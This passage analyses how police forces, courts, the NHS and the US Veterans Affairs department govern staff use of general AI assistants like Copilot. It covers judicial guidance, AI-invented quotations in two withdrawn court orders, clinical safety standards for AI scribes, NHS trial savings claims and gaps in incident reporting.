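Portland, Oregon, approved Copilot for its staff, elected officials and contractors in April 2026 but barred the Police Bureau from using it. Between May and September, police and city technology staff held at least eight meetings about using it in the bureau, according to records that Kaye obtained. By late August they had concluded that "Copilot at Police is feasible" and planned to "pilot, test and validate" it. More than 1,000 people in the bureau could eventually use it.

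A police spokesperson told Kaye that the work was in a "discovery phase" and that the bureau wanted to know whether Copilot could save time while it was short of staff. The records Kaye describes do not show officers using Copilot on cases. It is more worrying that the technology bureau already intended to pay for the first full year of deployment before a pilot had produced any results. People who have already budgeted for a tool and counted its users will find it harder to conclude that the pilot failed. The bureau was also asking the public at the time to comment on its policy for trials of new technology, and residents would have commented more usefully if they had known about this one.

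A smaller American police department may have no rule on AI tools. Handlogten (2026), in *Are your employees using AI tools you haven't approved?*, searched for state and federal guidance on police staff who use unapproved AI tools, and found none from any state attorney general or from the state offices that oversee access to criminal justice data. The June 2026 version of the FBI's security policy for that data mentions artificial intelligence once, in a passage about detecting malware. The policy's general rules on who may receive criminal records presumably still apply to a chatbot company, but an officer who uses a chatbot on her own phone to tidy up a report may not think of this as sharing records.

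### Guidance for judges

Senior judges in England and Wales issued guidance on AI in December 2023, and revised it in April and October 2025. The guidance covers judges, their clerks and other support staff. Judges have access to Microsoft's Copilot Chat on their official devices, and the guidance treats AI as potentially useful for summarising long texts, writing presentations and drafting emails. It advises against relying on AI for legal analysis, or for legal research that the judge cannot verify independently. Judges must not enter information into a public chatbot unless it is already public, and they remain personally responsible for everything issued in their name.

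Judges who follow this guidance do not generally have to disclose that they used AI. The usual justification is that a judge gives reasons, which the losing side can challenge on appeal without knowing how the judge prepared. This works well for mistakes of law, which appear in the reasons, but less well if a judge relies on an AI summary of 300 pages of evidence and the summary omits a letter that helps the losing side. The judgment would not mention the letter, and the losing side could not tell whether the judge had read it and found it unimportant or had never seen it.

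In the United States, the office that supports the federal courts circulated interim guidance on 31 July 2025. The guidance allows judges and staff to use and experiment with AI, but cautions them against delegating core judicial functions to it, such as deciding cases. It recommends that they independently verify everything AI produces and consider whether to disclose its use. It encourages each court to write its own policy.

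### Two withdrawn orders

Earlier that month, federal judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had withdrawn a decision in a shareholder lawsuit after a lawyer pointed out quotations that did not appear in the cases cited. Another federal judge, Henry Wingate of Mississippi, had replaced an order that temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. The first version of his order named parties who were not in the case and quoted words that were not in the law.

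Neither judge publicly explained the errors until October, after Senator Charles Grassley had written to both. Neals replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the rules of his chambers. Wingate replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search product, to help write a draft. Both said the drafts had gone out before the normal review was complete.

These accounts resemble the West Midlands case. Neals had given his staff a rule only by word of mouth, and an intern broke it. In all three places, a check that predated ChatGPT should have caught the error, but the document bypassed it. Neals has since put his rule in writing. Wingate now requires a second person to review each draft, with printed copies of the cited cases attached. The printouts are a good way to catch invented cases and quotations, but they would not reveal that a draft had left out important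 evidence.

Lawyers found both errors, which is how courts normally discover mistakes. In each case, at least one side had well-resourced lawyers who read every line. A tenant facing eviction without a lawyer would be much less likely to notice a false quotation.

### Who may restrict a judge's tools

A police force can order its staff to stop using Copilot, as Green did. Ministers and officials cannot order a judge how to decide a case, because judges must be free to rule against the government. This need for independence affects even routine oversight. If a government department could read a judge's prompts to check whether she was using an assistant properly, it could also see which arguments troubled her in a case against that department. She might then stop asking the assistant honest questions.

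Under the US federal rules described earlier, OMB presumes that AI used in bail and sentencing decisions is high-impact, but its memo binds only executive agencies, and federal judges make those decisions. A prison agency would therefore have to test a tool and get it independently reviewed before relying on it in such work, while a federal judge could use an AI assistant under interim guidance that recommends care.

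California's Rule 10.430 is binding and covers all work by court staff, but only the administrative tasks of judges. For deciding cases, the Judicial Council adopted a separate standard that only advises judges. Dividing judges' work this way respects their independence, but it puts the weaker rule on the use that could do the most harm. The division is also hard to apply to a summary, because a clerk may prepare it under the binding rule and a judge may then use it to decide a case under the advisory standard.

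The EU's AI Act also regulates the product itself. It lists as high-risk any system intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. From December 2027, a supplier will have to document and test such a system before a court can use it. The rules leave judges free to reach their own decisions. They may not cover a general assistant that a court bought for writing emails.

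Judicial independence limits who can supervise a judge, but the assistant can still be tested. A court could give outside researchers 300 closed cases, have them compare the assistant's summaries with the files, and publish how often a summary left out something that mattered to the result. No one would need to see a judge's prompts in a live case. Senior judges could then decide which uses to allow, and a judge who relied on the assistant for something it did badly would have known the risk.

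## Health agencies

English hospitals had a system for judging software safety long before they had AI assistants. The maker of a clinical product and the hospital that installs it must each work out how it could harm a patient and what would prevent that. Much of the system depends on the product's *intended purpose*, the use its maker describes. A program that calculates insulin doses has one intended purpose, so the maker and the hospital know what to test. Microsoft sells Copilot for general office work, but a doctor can also use it for clinical work, such as writing up an appointment.

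### How England checks clinical software

Medical device law covers software that its maker intends for purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces it in Great Britain. According to the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a product's labelling, instructions and advertising determine its intended purpose. A maker therefore cannot avoid the law by printing "this product is not for diagnosis" on a product if its website promises diagnoses. Devices in Class IIa and above need a certificate from an independent approved body.

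Two clinical safety standards apply alongside device law, DCB0129 for makers of health IT systems and DCB0160 for the organisations that use them. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, a maker must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. A hospital must assess and manage the risks of using the system in its own setting.

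The main documents are a *hazard log*, which lists the ways a system could contribute to harm, and a *safety case*, which gives the argument and evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a product that writes appointment notes might record a sister's penicillin allergy as the patient's own. The safety officer logs this hazard and rates its likelihood and potential harm. She then adds a safeguard, such as making the doctor confirm every allergy, and rates the risk again. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires suppliers to show each hazard's history from detection to monitoring, so the log should also record whether the safeguard worked. The hospital adds its own hazards, such as background noise in its emergency department.

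Buyers also use the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC), a questionnaire for suppliers that covers clinical safety, data protection and security, among other subjects.

| Rules | Who has to act | Latest revision |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device law | Maker | The 2002 regulations still apply; the MHRA issued guidance on AI scribes in July 2026 |
| DCB0129 | Maker | 2018, now under review |
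| DCB0160 | Organisation that uses the system | 2018, now under review |
| DTAC | Supplier, with the buyer checking its answers | February 2026, with a new form from 6 April |

NHS England's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* reports that the new DTAC form has 25% fewer questions, partly because it drops some that other checks already asked. HTN's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria refreshed to create “simpler, more trusted pathway”* (2026) reports that the clinical safety officer named on the form no longer has to take NHS Digital's training. Removing duplicate questions is sensible, but relaxing the training requirement now seems odd, because AI is bringing hazards that many officers have never assessed. The NHS Innovation Service's *Updated NHS England Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) form and guidance* (2026) states that the criteria focus on software-based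 health technologies, so they probably don't cover a general office assistant.

NHS England held 11 focus groups on the two DCB standards in 2025, and every group identified important gaps, including the governance of AI. Participants also thought the enforcement mechanisms were too weak. A consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*. For now, health bodies must "have regard to" the standards, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Recent changes in the law would let a revised version bind both health bodies and IT suppliers.

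Grimes and Oskrochi (2025), in *The NHS's digital blind spot*, write that some suppliers appear to treat safety documents as an afterthought. They want hospitals to demand safety evidence before buying. A hazard log that a supplier writes the week before a sale will look much like one that influenced the product's design, so a buyer could ask which features the supplier changed because of the log.

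### When an AI scribe is a medical device

An *AI scribe* listens to an appointment and drafts the notes or a letter. When NHS England set out to create its registry of scribe suppliers, it required their products to be Class I medical devices, the lowest-risk class. In July 2026 the MHRA decided that many scribes are not medical devices. York (2026) describes this as a reversal of NHS England's much broader position from April 2025.

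In the MHRA's nine examples, a scribe is not a medical device if it only transcribes or summarises the conversation, organises the information, suggests codes for conditions mentioned aloud, or drafts a letter, provided a clinician reviews the result. It becomes a device if its maker offers "generated insights" that include diagnoses, or if it orders tests without anyone's approval.

One pair of examples describes two identical scribes that summarise a conversation. Only one is a medical device, because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objected that hospitals could find similar technologies regulated differently because of how companies market them. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that the decision dismayed doctors and patient advocates, who said it relied on doctors to judge the accuracy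 of products they had no training to assess.

The MHRA's approach has a reasonable basis. If use by a doctor were enough to make software a device, Microsoft Word would be one. The approach also holds companies to their claims. But a summary that leaves out chest pain is equally dangerous whatever the advertisement promised. Device makers must also monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA, duties that other makers don't have. When a scribe is not a device, the hospital has to rely more on the clinical safety standards and its contract.

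NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* gives the hospital plenty to do. It should:

- get the supplier's DCB0129 safety case and write its own documents under DCB0160
- complete a DPIA
- connect the scribe to the patient record system
- train staff and make them approve every output before anyone acts on it
- collect and analyse its own data on accuracy, separately from the supplier's

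These rules still apply during a pilot, which may last up to four months. The supplier must also build in safeguards to keep the output within the intended use, because a doctor who can type free-text instructions might ask for a diagnosis.

*Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA to hospital leaders, asks boards to secure contractual rights to check performance when the AI model changes. A listing in NHS England's supplier registry does not replace this work. It confirms only that the supplier has completed its entry, and it is not an endorsement.

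### When a doctor uses Copilot instead

A consultant might ask Copilot to turn the Microsoft Teams transcript of an appointment into a letter to the patient's GP. Medical device law treats Copilot in this case much as it would treat a scribe, because drafting a letter for review is not a medical purpose. Even if the consultant asked Copilot for a diagnosis, Microsoft would not automatically take on a device maker's duties, because the MHRA does not regard a user's misuse as a new intended purpose. Microsoft could take on those duties if it advertised Copilot for diagnosis.

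The clinical safety work differs more. A scribe's supplier has to assess the hazards of writing clinical notes. NHS England's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* mentions an existing safety case and hazard log, but it forbids staff from using Copilot to make clinical decisions or interpret health data. A safety case for administrative use would give the consultant little information about how often a letter omits a symptom.

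| Duty | AI scribe that drafts a letter | Copilot, when asked for the same letter |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device duties | None, if drafting is all it does | None, unless Microsoft advertises a medical purpose |
| Maker's assessment | Supplier covers clinical note-taking under DCB0129 | A safety case exists, within rules that exclude clinical decisions |
| Hospital's assessment | Hospital covers its own clinics under DCB0160 | Hospital would need to assess this use before allowing it |
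| Accuracy in service | Supplier reports on performance and the hospital audits notes | Hospital has to arrange its own audit |
| Checking each letter | Consultant | Consultant |

When the maker disclaims clinical use, the remaining duties fall on the hospital and the consultant. A hospital has a non-delegable duty of care, so it stays responsible for its patients' treatment even if another company contributed to a mistake. It can use a contract to recover some of the cost from a supplier, but would probably struggle if the contract excluded the use that went wrong. A hospital that encourages doctors to write letters with Copilot has chosen a clinical use for it, and ought to write a safety case for that use.

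NHS England wants AI scribes connected to the patient record because staff who copy text by hand can put it in the wrong patient's file. Copilot doesn't remove this risk, because NHS England says it should not have access to patient record systems. The restriction protects confidentiality, but a consultant who drafts a letter in Copilot then has to copy it into the record by hand.

Microsoft also sells Dragon Copilot, which automates clinical documentation. The company describes it as a Class I medical device for which a clinical safety officer has completed DCB0129. Because the names are similar, a busy doctor could easily assume that both products have been through the same checks.

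### How the NHS widened Copilot's permitted uses

In July 2025, NHS.net Connect's *M365 Copilot and M365 Copilot Chat (Web) Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) banned "any clinical activity" and the entry of patients' health information. By February 2026, a new version of the policy (2026) allowed "clinical administration" with sensitive information, but still prohibited any activity that requires clinical judgement.

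The line between administrative and clinical work is hard to apply to a letter to a GP. Typing the letter is administration, but deciding which of the patient's remarks to include takes clinical judgement, and Copilot makes a first selection whenever it summarises them.

Staff may also find conflicting instructions. A copy of the NHS's *M365 Copilot FAQs* archived in May 2026 still included the older ban on all clinical activity. In Patient Safety Learning's *Copilot has arrived in the NHS*, an NHS patient safety manager asked for clear rules about what staff could enter and examples of safe everyday tasks, writing that without them "it feels risky to experiment".

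### What the NHS trial measured

The evidence for the national rollout comes from a trial in which more than 30,000 staff at 90 NHS organisations used Microsoft 365 Copilot. The UK government's *Major NHS AI trial delivers unprecedented time and cost savings* (2025) announces an average saving of 43 minutes per person per day but does not explain how it was measured. Microsoft's UK chief executive called it "a reported 43 minutes", which suggests that users estimated the saving themselves, as they did in the central government trials.

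The government also equated 43 minutes a day with five weeks a year, which is correct only for someone who works all 260 weekdays of the year and saves 43 minutes on each.

The projections for the whole NHS are harder to reconcile. In October 2025 the government expected a full rollout to save up to 400,000 hours a month. About 83,000 of those hours would come from taking notes in a million online meetings. That is five minutes per meeting, so the figure looks like an assumed saving multiplied by the number of meetings. The government's estimate of money saved assumed 100,000 users. If the estimate of hours did too, each user would save four hours a month, or about 12 minutes per working day. In June 2026 NHS England cited the same trial for a saving of "millions of hours" a month. That is consistent with 505,000 users each saving 43 minutes a day, but not with the earlier total.

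Neither announcement gives an error rate, a comparison with staff who did not have Copilot, or any effect on patients. When the trial started, NHS.net Connect's *M365 Copilot Pilot Acceptable Use Policy* told participants not to use Copilot in clinical scenarios and to refuse a licence unless they agreed not to let its output guide clinical decisions. The results are therefore poor evidence about the clinicians' letters and discharge work that NHS England now expects Copilot to help with, though they may be fair evidence about emails and board papers. The Next Web's *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* values the contract at about £120 million, or roughly £240 per person. A small part of that would pay experts to check several hundred letters against the records they are based on.

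### Chat tools in American veterans' hospitals

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former military personnel, let clinicians use general-purpose AI assistants with patient information from the start. In January 2026, three months into a review, its independent inspector general warned of a risk to patients. Its *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two authorised tools: VA GPT, which the department made, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Clinicians can paste in a patient's details, ask for a note or summary, and copy the answer into the health record or use it to help make a medical decision.

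Two small teams, one with three employees, ran the department's work on AI in health care. They introduced the tools for clinical use without coordinating with the National Center for Patient Safety, the department's safety office. The watchdog found no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI, so the department could not spot and correct patterns of errors.

The watchdog's full report, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June. The department had no means of measuring how much clinicians used the tools, but two employees had built an app where colleagues could share prompts. Of the 135 prompts in it, 79 were clinical:

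| Purpose of the clinical prompt | Number |
|---|---|
| Writing clinical notes | 56 |
| Summarising patient care | 17 |
| Other | 6 |

People who share prompts are probably keener than their colleagues, so the proportion may not hold for all staff, but it shows that writing notes was an established use. Nobody at the department was responsible for checking these prompts or testing the answers they produced. The watchdog cited a 2025 study of AI-written clinical documents in which the hallucination rate was 1.5%. If left uncorrected, 44% of those hallucinations could have affected diagnosis or treatment. Newer models would probably do better, but the department had no error rate of its own to compare.

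The department was also testing a dedicated scribe, which it classified as high-impact AI, so the federal safeguards applied. It did not classify the chat tools as high-impact, although most of the clinical prompts were for work similar to the scribe's. The chat tools were therefore not among the 90 deployed high-impact uses for which the department completed its paperwork in April.

AI leaders at the department compared the tools to a search engine. The watchdog rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that can go straight into a patient's record. One leader said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level", which in practice left individual clinicians to manage the risks of using prompts that nobody had tested. The watchdog accepted that the guidance matched the White House's instruction to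 remove unnecessary bureaucracy.

#### Why the incident reports were silent

VA staff submit about 180,000 reports a year of medical errors and near misses. The watchdog searched them for mentions of AI and found none. The tools may have caused few problems, but the reporting system was unlikely to reveal them because it had no category for AI and notes written with AI carried no label. If a patient received the wrong drug because an AI-written summary omitted an allergy, a safety manager would probably file the report under medication. If AI had contributed to one report in a thousand, there would be 180 such reports a year with no way to identify them.

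The safety office had asked in 2025 for an AI category in the reporting system, but the Defense Health Agency, which shares the system, had made no formal decision. After the January memo, the department revived the request and gave the safety office a seat on its AI assessment subcommittee. The department also plans to teach staff to recognise when AI played a part in an incident.

The department accepted the June report's recommendations, one of them only in principle. It promised guidance on testing before deployment, monitoring, training for specific uses and penalties for misuse. The target date for the guidance is April 2027, 15 months after the first warning, and the plan does not include a pause in clinical use until then.

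#### The watchdog's own use of Copilot

The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts, documents and questionnaire responses for this report. Graham (2026) covered this practice in September in *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits*. The inspectors used standard prompts that colleagues had reviewed and evaluated, then compared the output with the sources. They concluded that this was not high-impact AI because it was not the principal basis for their decisions.

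The inspectors' own use of AI was consistent with their criticism, since they took the precautions they found missing elsewhere and their mistakes would not go into a patient's record. But their check could still miss omissions, and the report does not give an error rate for their prompts. Including one would have set a useful example for the hospitals.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) planned a pilot to learn how its employees use more sophisticated AI tools and what a wider deployment would require, according to *HHS plans AI pilot for employees who need more than chatbots* (Kelley, 2026). VA's experience suggests that HHS should settle how staff will report errors before the pilot starts.

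### Hazard logs in other public services

A hazard log would suit a council or benefits office well, because it starts from harm to a person. A housing department does not need to foresee every prompt to know that a summary might leave out something dangerous. That hazard is the same in a complaint, a repair request or a note of a home visit, so a list of hazards should grow more slowly than a list of uses. The start of a log for the housing officer's assistant might look like this:

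| Hazard | Possible harm | Safeguard | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary omits mould in a child's bedroom | The child becomes ill while the repair waits | Manager reads the full complaint if it mentions a child or anyone's health | Monthly comparison of summaries with complaints |
| Assistant invents a rule about homelessness | A family loses its right to accommodation | Officer links every rule to the official text | A reviewer follows the links in 20 decisions |
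| Assistant mixes up two tenants | Private details go to the wrong address | Staff start a new conversation for each tenant | Count of misdirected letters |

The safety case is harder to transfer. Like a risk assessment, it covers one use, so a council would need one for complaint summaries and another for homelessness decisions. The council would also need someone with the time and authority of a clinical safety officer. The head of complaints could do the job for her own service, but someone who did not choose the tool should review her work. Otherwise the log could become the kind of afterthought that Grimes and Oskrochi describe.

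Incident reporting would take little extra work to start, because most councils already investigate complaints and an investigator could ask each time whether staff had used an AI tool. To get a reliable answer, the council would have to label AI-written text, as NHS policy requires for Copilot. It should also record near misses, such as an invented rule that an officer caught before sending a letter, since these are the errors staff are best placed to notice. To find omissions, it would still have to compare summaries with the original complaints.
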